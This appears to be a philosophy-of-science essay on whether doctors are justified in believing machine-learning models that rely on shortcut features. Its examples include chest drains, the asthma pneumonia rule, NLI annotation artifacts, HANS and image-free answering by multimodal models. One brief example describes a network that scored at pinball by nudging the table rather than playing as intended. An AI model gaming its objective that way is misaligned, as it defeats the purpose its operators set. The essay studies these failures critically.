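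One might question how Ochoa measures distance. A few spores landing elsewhere five thousand years ago could have changed the shape of the fungus, and safety allows close worlds to have different pasts. The world in which Annie's ticket wins would then be far away if distance depends on how much is different, but close if it depends on how small a change each planet needed at the start. Ochoa could reply that a vast number of planets would still each have needed their own small change.

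If the example succeeds, it undermines the argument that shortcuts are acceptable when the beliefs they produce are safe. Suppose a national law fixes which scanner every hospital must use for which patients, and changing it would take decades. Errors that depend on a change in practice would then be remote possibilities, and beliefs based on the marker could be safe for that reason alone. Like Annie, the doctor would have a safe belief that still rested on a statistic. The law would make the statistic hold for longer, but it wouldn't give her any new evidence about her patient.

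Other critics argue that knowledge does not require safety. *Luck and Normative Achievements* compares knowledge with justified belief and morally worthy action. It argues that the latter two exclude some kinds of luck but can survive "modal luck", the kind that safety rules out. Knowledge, or at least some of it, is the same sort of achievement, so it should survive modal luck too. If that is right, showing that the doctor's belief could easily have been false does not show that she lacks knowledge.

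### Whether justification is enough to act on

A process reliabilist about justification need not take a side in most of these disputes. Nozick, Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard were proposing conditions on knowledge, which Gettier had already distinguished from justified true belief. Vandenburgh criticizes the view that reliability makes a model trustworthy, but he finds it plausible that people are justified in believing accurate models. The challenge to pure reliabilism depends on the premise that such beliefs are unjustified, and neither safety nor sensitivity supports that premise.

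Vandenburgh responds that justification without knowledge is worth too little. In the Blue Bus case, the court may not stop looking for witnesses or punish the company on the basis of the 80 percent figure. A common explanation is that people need to know something before they may stop inquiring about it or act on it. Some philosophers add that people should believe only what they know. If a doctor ought to meet these standards before she trusts a model, she may not rely on her belief just because it is justified.

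The point about ending an inquiry is persuasive. A doctor who has read only "pneumonia" on a screen should usually look at the scan as well. The point about action fits courts better than it fits medicine, where doctors constantly treat conditions that they do not know their patients have. Suppose that treating a patient with pneumonia does five times as much good as treating a patient without it does harm. If p is the probability of pneumonia, treatment is worthwhile on average when

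5p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above one in six, or about 17 percent. A patient with the marker has a 95 percent chance of having pneumonia at hospital A. At hospital B, which marks everybody, the chance is only 10 percent. The doctor should treat the first patient and look for more evidence about the second, and she can decide this without knowing whether either has pneumonia.

The doctor still needs the right probability, and her belief about that can also be true by luck. If the radiographers at hospital A could easily have started marking every scan last week, her belief that 95 percent of marked patients have pneumonia is unsafe, even if they didn't. The lung sign gives her a lower probability at A than the mark does, but its error rates are the same at both hospitals. A doctor who relies on it therefore needs only the local rate of pneumonia to work out how likely her patient is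 to have it.

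## What makes a feature the wrong one

Many people would still say that the marker rule uses the wrong feature, even at hospital A in a year when the radiographers keep their habits. Their complaint can't be about errors, because the rule makes fewer there than the lung rule does. A critic who calls a feature wrong could be applying any of four tests:

1. Stability: the feature stops predicting the label when conditions change, which makes it a shortcut feature.
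2. Causation: nothing causal ties the feature to the condition the model is supposed to detect.
3. Expertise: a competent expert would not use the feature to make this judgement.
4. Purpose: using the feature defeats the purpose for which people wanted the prediction.

A hospital token that predicts pneumonia only because developers pooled two datasets fails all four tests. The tests give conflicting results for two features that real medical models have used, chest drains and a history of asthma.

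### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model might detect the chest drain, the tube used to treat it, instead of the collapse. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured how much difference the drain makes to a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without drains. He then recorded which of the test X-rays showed a drain.

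| Cases | AUC | Share of "pneumothorax" outputs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | not reported |

Doctors had already treated 80 percent of the pneumothoraces in the test set with drains, so the overall score mostly measures how well the network finds treated cases. A program that only looked for drains would find that 80 percent and miss every untreated case. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network was worst at finding the patients without drains, who still need a diagnosis.

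The exact size of the gap is uncertain. If both groups had the same comparison patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, which is higher than the reported 0.87. The gap alone also doesn't prove that the network used the drains, because untreated cases might be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar problem in a model for hip fractures, which caught 98.1 percent of fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of the subtle ones, and that difference can be explained without a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence, because it found that models' confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher when the X-ray showed a drain. This was true even for patients who had no pneumothorax, so a more visible collapse can't be the whole explanation.

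*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in this collection came from radiology reports, and that some X-rays taken after treatment still have positive labels. On such an X-ray, a model that detects the drain may agree with the label even if the lung has largely recovered. To avoid relying on these labels, the paper repeated its main experiment on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

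The stability test is inconclusive for drains. Many hospitals use them, so a drain would still predict pneumothorax in X-rays from a new site, and external validation might not expose the problem. The correlation disappears only among untreated patients. Whether the drain counts as a shortcut feature therefore depends on whether the hospital uses the model before or after treatment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a non-causal feature, but a pneumothorax does cause doctors to insert a drain. They presumably mean that the drain is not part of the disease. It appears on the X-ray because a doctor decided to insert it, whereas the trapped air is there whether or not anyone has noticed it. Expert judgment doesn't settle whether a feature is the wrong one either. A radiologist who sees a drain has good evidence that somebody diagnosed a pneumothorax, though she would not use it to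 make the diagnosis herself.

The purpose test explains the fault best. An emergency department wants to find untreated patients, and a model that depends on drains will tend to miss them. A researcher looking for old cases in a hospital's archive could use the same model without much harm.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients.

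Another program in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, those the researchers asked thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight away, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

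A model trained on these records estimates one probability, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs another:

P(death | asthma, the care asthmatics usually received)

P(death | asthma, sent home).

Suppose 11 percent of all pneumonia patients die. Suppose also that 5 percent of those with asthma die under the usual care, but 20 percent would die at home. A model that estimates a 5 percent risk of death for the asthmatics is right about the recorded outcomes. If a hospital sends 1,000 of them home because their estimated risk is low, about 200 will die instead of 50.

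Further standard tests would not have revealed this, because the patients in the held-back data had received the same aggressive care, as would patients at any other hospital that treated asthmatics in the usual way. A direct test would mean sending asthmatics home to see how many died, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical. He also attributes the pattern partly to asthmatics often seeking care sooner. That advantage might partly persist in patients sent home, so some of the apparent protection could be real.

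The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem in the network, for example by removing the feature and retraining, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. It might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason without anyone noticing. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct that by changing one number.

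Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that people can both read and edit. It calculates

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features,

where each f is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The model again rated asthma as protective, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognized as problems. A doctor can flatten or redraw such a curve. The edited model would probably score slightly worse on the recorded outcomes, since the pattern was true of them, even though it would be a better guide to admission.

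Asthma passes most of the tests, and only the purpose test gives a clear reason to reject it. Its link with survival held across the project's hospitals and would have continued until a hospital acted on the model. Asthma also has a causal effect on survival, through intensive care. Doctors consider asthma when they assess these patients, although they treat it as a reason for more concern.

A reliabilist can explain this failure. The belief that an asthmatic patient will probably survive under the usual care is justified, because the model is reliable about that. The belief that she would be safe at home needs a further inference, and Goldman requires such an inference to be conditionally reliable. This inference isn't, because it can lead from a true premise about recorded deaths to a false conclusion about patients at home. The explanation seems right, but it leaves the hospital with a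 practical difficulty, because no one could ethically send asthmatic patients home to count the inference's errors. The researchers instead found the bad inference by reading a rule and asking doctors about it.

### Features that people cannot recognize

A feature can also pass the stability test but fail the expertise test. A stable proxy is a feature that people did not intend the model to use, or cannot see, but that keeps predicting the label wherever the model is used. It may serve the purpose perfectly well, even though no expert would think of using it.

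| Feature | Stable | Causally tied to the outcome | Used by experts | Serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital token in pooled datasets | No | No | No | No |
| Drain, for finding new cases | Only after treatment | Yes, as an effect | Not for diagnosis | No |
| Asthma, for deciding admission | Until hospitals act on it | Yes, through treatment | Yes, as a sign of danger | No |
| Stable proxy | Yes | Often unknown | No | It can |

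In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) contrasts such features with those behind Clever Hans behaviour. One of his examples of that behaviour is a network that beat human players at a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, that much nudging would soon have ended the game.

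In the Actually Smart Hans Problem, the network succeeds by using features that are very useful for prediction and discovery and occur throughout large, complex datasets, but that people find hard or impossible to recognize. Nobody has the concepts to understand why the network succeeds or to build their own theory from its success. Boge considers this a problem because scientists want to make correct predictions and to know the "right reasons" for them.

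His evidence comes mainly from physics. In one study, a network learned to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. The researchers then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped distinguish collisions containing the particle. In one version of the simulation, the network then performed no better than chance. It had apparently computed the equivalent of the mass from simpler measurements. In another study, a network learned to predict a pendulum's motion using three internal units. One tracked the damping, another the spring constant, and the third did almost nothing.

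Researchers already had names for all these quantities, and in the pendulum study they could interpret the units only because they knew what to plot them against. The experiments therefore show that a network can find a useful quantity it wasn't given, but not that any network has found one unknown to science. Boge says only that this could easily happen. His best candidate is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements in two-thirds of cases, but they did not directly improve anyone's understanding of why proteins fold as they do.

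### Signals and artefacts

A feature that people cannot see might be either a real property of the object or an artefact of the way a camera or a network processes its input. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that machine learning needs a theory to distinguish the two.

He starts from images that someone has altered slightly to fool a network, such as a photograph of a panda that a network then classified as a gibbon. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on altered images could classify new, natural ones. The features responsible helped to predict the correct label, though they looked meaningless to people and many researchers had assumed they were random noise learned from the training images. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate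 on natural images.

Buckner does not conclude that such features belong to pandas. Lens flare in a photograph shows the position and brightness of the light source, but its shape depends largely on the lens. While Buckner was living in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so although the jagged shape was not part of the forest, an aura perfectly predicted that he was cycling through it on a sunny day.

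Buckner also doesn't think that science should discard every artefact. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together, the sum overshoots at the jump. The overshoot gives the wrong height for the signal, but it is still useful for locating the jump. For Buckner, whether a feature counts as an artefact can itself depend on the purpose of the investigation. He also warns against rejecting features merely because people can't perceive them. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans.

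Buckner suggests two ways to investigate a doubtful feature. The first is to check whether very different networks all detect it. If they do, it is less likely to come from the design of any one network. This test would not help with drains, since networks trained on the same X-rays could all learn to detect them. The second is to check whether changing the feature changes anything else. AlphaFold's first version beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and Buckner speculates that it may have used complex patterns spread across the whole protein. If chemists could use those patterns to produce a fold they wanted, the patterns would be more than artefacts.

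Intervention is a sensible test for sciences that aim to control what they study, although Buckner allows that it may be too strict for some sciences. It is a poor test for diagnosis. A cough fails the test because suppressing it does not cure pneumonia, but it is still a good reason to suspect pneumonia. A chest drain passes because inserting one treats a pneumothorax.

### A proxy that never fails

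Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a faint pattern spread over the whole X-ray. Radiologists can't see the pattern, just as clinicians can't see the signals of a patient's race that networks detect. The network is right for 95 percent of patients, treated and untreated, at every hospital where anyone will ever use it. Both sides need to say whether a doctor who believes its output has a justified belief.

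A process reliabilist should say that belief in a model's output can be justified even if the model relies on a feature its developers didn't intend, because their expectations make no difference to how often the output is true. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a related view called computational reliabilism, which rejects the idea that justification must come from surveying an algorithm's inner workings. One can also reach this verdict without reliabilism. Vandenburgh suggests that an accurate model's output is evidence that the output is true, so believing it fits the evidence of someone who has no reason to doubt it.

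A reliabilist who says yes must give the same verdict on cruder features. If radiographers everywhere always marked pneumonia patients as they do at hospital A, the marker rule would be as good a source of justified belief as the faint pattern. He must also accept that someone may justifiably believe the output without learning anything about the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that both match a phenomenon's outputs perfectly, though only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist who takes her model's structure to be the phenomenon's structure will be right with one and wrong with the other, and she can't tell from the model's accuracy which she has. Boge's scientists need to know this, though a doctor choosing a treatment may not.

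Another assumption is that the proxy never fails. Buckner relates features of this kind to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Similarly, a network's past successes fit both a pattern that will always accompany pneumonia and one that will stop doing so next year. The reliabilist can say that the doctor's belief is justified if the pattern lasts, whether or not she can tell that it will. But someone who knew why pneumonia produces the pattern would have more reason to expect it to last. This is a good argument for seeking an explanation, although the explanation serves here as evidence of reliability.

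Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp also gets accurate beliefs from a device he does not understand, but his case is weaker evidence against the reliabilist's answer than it seems. His implant responds to the temperature itself, so if his beliefs are unjustified, an unintended feature cannot be the reason. He does not know he has the implant, he finds his constant thoughts about the temperature slightly puzzling, and he never checks a thermometer. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that he lacks curiosity and conscientiousness, though it attributes this to the surgery. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, denies that his beliefs are even reliably formed. The implant reliably puts thoughts into his head, but he accepts them without reflection, and accepting puzzling thoughts that way is not generally reliable. Goldman's explanation was that people judge such cases by comparing them with familiar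 ways of forming beliefs, and that Truetemp's matches none of the good ones. A doctor who has read good studies of the network knows what her source is and how often it has been right. If that is what Truetemp lacks, his case shows at most that she needs evidence of reliability, which she can have without understanding the pattern.

An explanationist will say the doctor's belief is not justified, however long the proxy lasts. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), opacity is "straightforwardly problematic" when people need to justify belief in a network's outputs, because they cannot evaluate everything relevant that led to an output. A doctor who can't explain why a model recommends one decision over another may reasonably doubt that the decision is justified.

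This answer has a serious drawback in science, because it implies that a biologist is not justified in believing one of AlphaFold2's predictions on the strength of its record alone. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to a similar worry, that scientists cannot properly rely on a network unless they can trust someone to understand it. An explanationist could reply that the prediction is a hypothesis for the biologist to test in the laboratory. Testing it is often a good idea, but if AlphaFold2 is about as accurate as laboratory experiments, it is hard to see why only the experimental result should justify belief.

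The explanationist must also accept that her objection, like the argument from Safety*, applies equally to an opaque network that uses the intended signs in the lung.

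## What robustness tests assume

A reliabilist who does not ask doctors to understand a model still has to say how anyone can find out whether it is reliable. The reliabilist can propose better tests, such as one at hospital B, which would have exposed the marker rule, but somebody has to think of testing there. If choosing a good test requires an idea of what the model responds to, testing may depend on the same insight that explanationists demand.

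### Target, modifier and tolerance

People call a model robust if it keeps working when conditions change, but no model keeps working under every change. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, summarize an account that Freiesleben and Grote proposed in 2023 to make the word more precise. The target is the thing that should stay stable, usually a model's performance. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the population of patients. Only changes that people can reasonably expect in the context count. The tolerance is the loss of accuracy that people will accept, which depends on how costly errors are. A model's accuracy is then robust if

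accuracy before the change − accuracy after it ≤ tolerance

for every change that counts.

Suppose the modifier is the hospital, the expected change is a move from A to B, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The lung rule is robust because it scores 85 percent at both hospitals, but the marker rule falls from 95 to 10 percent and fails the test. If the modifier is instead the age of the patients at A, and radiographers use markers the same way for young and old patients, the marker rule may be robust too. Robustness also has to come with a good score, because a program that calls everybody healthy has a stable AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

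The definition lets the tester choose the modifier, and the usual tests differ in what she must know before choosing.

| Test | What changes | What she measures | What she must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the deployment population | Nothing on purpose | Share of correct outputs | Who the patients will be, and the sampled patients' diagnoses |
| External validation | The site | Accuracy or AUC at the new site | Which sites resemble the places of use |
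| Subgroup scores | The group of patients | The lowest score of any group | Which groups matter, and who belongs to each |
| Edited inputs | One feature | How the output or accuracy changes | Which feature to edit, and whether the edit changes the right answer |
| Partial inputs | A whole part of the input disappears | How much accuracy remains | Which part a correct answer should depend on |

### A test that names no feature

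A random sample requires no knowledge of features at all. Suppose a hospital draws N patients at random from the deployment population and checks the model's output for each. The probability that the success rate in the sample will differ from the model's true accuracy by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

For 1,000 patients and a difference of five percentage points, that is about 1.3 percent. The formula holds for both the marker rule and the lung rule.

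Grote and colleagues point out three limits of such guarantees. The guarantees apply only before the hospital draws its sample, since an unlucky sample can mislead. They also assume that developers have not used the sample to choose between models, because the chosen model's score would then tend to overstate its performance. And they cover only patients from the population that the hospital sampled.

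Applying the result to next year's patients takes a further inference, that next year will resemble this one. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that nobody can justify this inference without circularity, because the statistical theory that might support it already assumes some stable source of cases. They recommend a strategy from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz that does not need the assumption. It keeps a record of how well each available method has predicted so far and averages the methods' predictions, giving more weight to the successful ones. With m methods and n rounds, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

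1.78 × √(ln m / n),

which is about six percentage points for three methods and 1,000 rounds. This holds however the world changes. But the best of the three may still be bad, and the strategy works only if someone finds out the right answer after each round.

A process reliabilist can accept that the inference is circular, since he does not require anyone to prove that a process is reliable. The difficulty does not favour explanationism either, because someone who knows exactly how the marker rule works must still assume that the radiographers will keep their habits.

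A more practical weakness of random samples is that they contain few rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual combination of features, a random sample of 1,000 will include no such patient about 37 percent of the time. If it includes one, an error on that patient will hardly change the score. To learn about rare cases, a tester has to seek them out.

### Answering without the premise

Language researchers ran into this problem in 2018 with natural language inference. In this task, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and has to say whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that contradicted it.

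In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. If a correct answer required comparing the hypothesis with the premise, the classifier should have done little better than always giving the most common label.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres as in training | MultiNLI, other genres |
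|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Classifier that reads only the hypothesis | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

The workers left clues in how they wrote the sentences. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never", a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose, and an entailed sentence by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example with animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick. Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their classifier was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Researchers still train such baselines, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language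 Inference* (2026).

A high score without the premise shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model that reads both sentences might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if their classifier had labeled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. They tested three strong models that read both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On the familiar genres of MultiNLI, its scores were 77.0, 87.6 and 64.1 percent.

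The researchers concluded that the models owed most of their success to the easy examples. That is true, but two-thirds of the SNLI examples were easy, so most of any good model's correct answers would be on easy examples. The gap of about 20 points between accuracy on the easy and hard examples is better evidence that the models used the clues, although the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons. The models also did much better on the hard examples than the one in three they could expect to get right by guessing.

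Deleting the easy examples may not repair a dataset. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two classes. Some easy examples are also worth learning from, such as those a model can solve by knowing that a dog is an animal.

### Sentences that break the rule

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) first guessed three rules that a model might follow, then wrote sentences on which each rule fails. According to the broadest rule, a premise entails any sentence made up of words from the premise. A model that follows it will infer "the doctor paid the actor" from "the doctor was paid by the actor". One of the narrower rules covers only unbroken runs of words from the premise, and the other covers only complete grammatical units within it. Their test set, HANS, contains 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, and the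 rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

All four models in the study scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS they were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer, but when the rules gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, where guessing would give 50. One of the models, which had scored about 72 percent on MultiNLI in Gururangan and colleagues' tests, was close to zero for all three rules when they gave the wrong answer. BERT, then the state of the art, did better on some sentence types. It scored 39 percent on one type in which two people were joined by "and", but 0 percent when the hypothesis swapped who did what to whom.

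A program that answers "entailment" to everything would score about the same as the models on HANS, but it could not do well on MultiNLI. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the models followed something like the three rules. Strange sentences might have confused the models, but confused models would probably have made mistakes on both entailment and non-entailment cases.

McCoy and colleagues based their guesses on the training data and the models' designs. In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the broadest rule and only 261 that contradicted it. One model ignores word order, one processes words in sequence, and one uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar, so each seemed likely to adopt a different rule. The design did make some difference, since the model with the grammar diagrams did best on the unbroken runs of words. But all four models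 failed on all three rules, as the counts alone would have suggested. When the researchers added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe.

### Medical questions without the images

Multimodal models, which take both text and images, have made the partial-input test important again. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six of these models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images. They then asked the same questions without the images.

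| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

A small drop in score without the image shows a shortcut only if the right answer should depend on the image. A good doctor might also recognize a disease from the description alone. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent on these with the image and 37.7 percent without it, while guessing would give 20 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without the image because it often refused to answer, which was the sensible response.

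GPT-5's advantage over guessing when it couldn't see the image seems to have come in large part from clues in the wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant answers from other questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9 percent, because the image makes irrelevant options easy to rule out.

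Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four models from 2025 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, with no sign of doubt. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. This repeats the 2018 experiment, with X-rays removed instead of premises. Both experiments show that the questions contain clues, but they don't measure how much another model relies on them.

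The wording of such a test affects the result. To find questions that can be answered without the image, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 got fewer answers right when told this than when Asadi and colleagues asked the questions as though the image were there, so this check can miss questions that models can answer without the image.

Models can still answer many questions without the images after a benchmark has been filtered to prevent this. MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, had already removed questions that text-only models could answer, but GPT-5.1 still got 829 of the 1,730 right without images. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain scans, balanced the answers to remove clues from the text. The text-only score was still 49.4 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for guessing. Clinicians who saw the scans scored 48.9 percent on a subset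 of 100 questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks. On what was left of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. Both results look worse than they are. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so three models guessing independently would between them get

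1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent

of the questions right. The filter would therefore remove about half the benchmark even if every question needed its image; it actually removed 77 percent. It also keeps only the questions on which a model's image-free answer was wrong. A model that ignored the images and always repeated its earlier answers would score zero on these, not 20 percent. The researchers themselves warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute.

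*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about particular clues. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6 percent with the full input, 54.0 percent without the image and 29.7 percent with only the answer options. The researchers then edited the options in 306 questions whose correct option was longer or more specific than the others, to narrow the gap. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often, so the edits had not simply made the questions harder in general. Rewriting an option can make it more plausible as well as longer, which may explain part of the shift.

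### What a removal test leaves open

A model that answers a question correctly without the image did not need the image for that answer, but it may still use the image when it has one. Similarly, if someone can recognize a caller by either the number on the screen or the voice, she will still recognize the caller when the screen is covered, so covering it will not reveal which she normally uses.

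*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges this problem. It labels each answer by comparing the model's answers with and without the image, then checks whether the model's internal activity predicts the label. The comparison is only a proxy for whether the model used the image, because the output alone does not show this. Wang and colleagues avoid the question by defining a "route" as an observable path from part of the input to the answer and making no claim about the model's hidden workings.

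What replaces the image also matters. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten models to decline questions when the image is blank or shows the wrong thing. Before training, they answered 45 to 88 percent of such questions as if they had the right image. Afterwards they did so for 3 to 18 percent, though they also declined some questions with valid images. Blank images no longer caused any of these errors, but wrong images from the same field still did, so a test that used only blank images would have missed the remaining errors.

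### Two to the power of n

The objection to relying on tests is that no hospital has diagnosed scans with every possible combination of features. If a scan has n features, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,048,576 for 20 features and more than a billion for 30.

1. A targeted test changes some features and leaves the rest alone.
2. Nobody can test every combination.
3. The tester must therefore choose which features to change.
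4. To choose well, she needs an idea of which features the model uses.
5. Such an idea is insight into how the model works.
6. Better testing therefore depends on insight into how the model works.

Robustness tests usually don't need to try every combination of features. Changing 20 features one at a time takes 20 edits per scan, and changing every pair takes another 190. These edits would miss a model that uses the marker only when three other conditions hold, but the marker rule and the rules in HANS are much simpler. A bigger difficulty is that scans don't come with a list of features, and nobody would list a scanner's invisible traces without already suspecting them.

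External validation avoids the list, because everything that differs between two hospitals changes at once, including features that nobody has thought of. But features that are the same at both hospitals go untested. If a third hospital uses markers as A does, the marker rule will pass there. Suppose one hospital in five marks every scan. The chance that five hospitals picked at random include none of these is

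0.8⁵ = 33 percent,

and it takes 14 hospitals to bring the chance below 5 percent. Hospitals that share data with one another may also be more alike than hospitals picked at random. And each site has to supply enough ill patients for a useful estimate, which the Indiana hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study, with 39 cases, did not.

### Finding the groups from the errors

Another reply is to let a program find the groups. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail on cases where the shortcut is missing, so its mistakes may reveal a group that the developers overlooked. Some methods infer the groups from the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model, then train a second model to do well on all of them.

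*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work in general without further assumptions. Its example uses two datasets of images, each image showing a 0 or 1 in red or green. Each dataset comes in equal parts from two environments. In the first dataset, the digit's shape matches the label 75 percent of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other, so shape is the stable feature. In the second, colour matches the label 85 percent of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other, so colour is the stable feature.

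Pooling the two environments makes the datasets statistically identical. In each, shape matches the label in 75 percent of cases, colour matches it in 85 percent, and both match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75 percent. No method can identify the stable feature from the pooled images and labels. The researchers trained several methods on both datasets and tested them on new images in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

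| Method | Knows the environments | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments from an ordinary model | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to a simple model's mistakes | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM, which looks for features that are stable across environments | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

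EIIL assumes that the ordinary model has learned the unstable feature. It scored well on the first dataset because this was true there. On the second dataset, the ordinary model had mostly learned the stable feature, so EIIL's correction pushed it toward the unstable one.

Extra information about each case, such as its date or location, can fill the gap if it meets two conditions. Grouping the cases by this information must not change how the stable features predict the label. For each unstable feature, however, there must be some grouping that does change how it predicts the label. With H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known, the conditions are

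H(Y | stable features, group) = H(Y | stable features) for every grouping, and

H(Y | unstable feature, group) < H(Y | unstable feature) for at least one.

Lin and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect a smile and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. Their method did not have the gender labels. With one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, its accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6 percent, no better than ordinary training. With seven annotations, its accuracy was 67.3 percent. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0 percent.

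Choosing information that meets the conditions takes some knowledge of hospitals. The name of the hospital breaks the first condition. A patient with the lung sign has an 85 percent chance of pneumonia at A but only a 39 percent chance at B, so the lung sign would look unstable too, and the name wouldn't separate it from the marker. The date of the scan would work at A if the radiographers changed their habits during the year and the patients stayed the same, but somebody would have to know that or have reason to think so.

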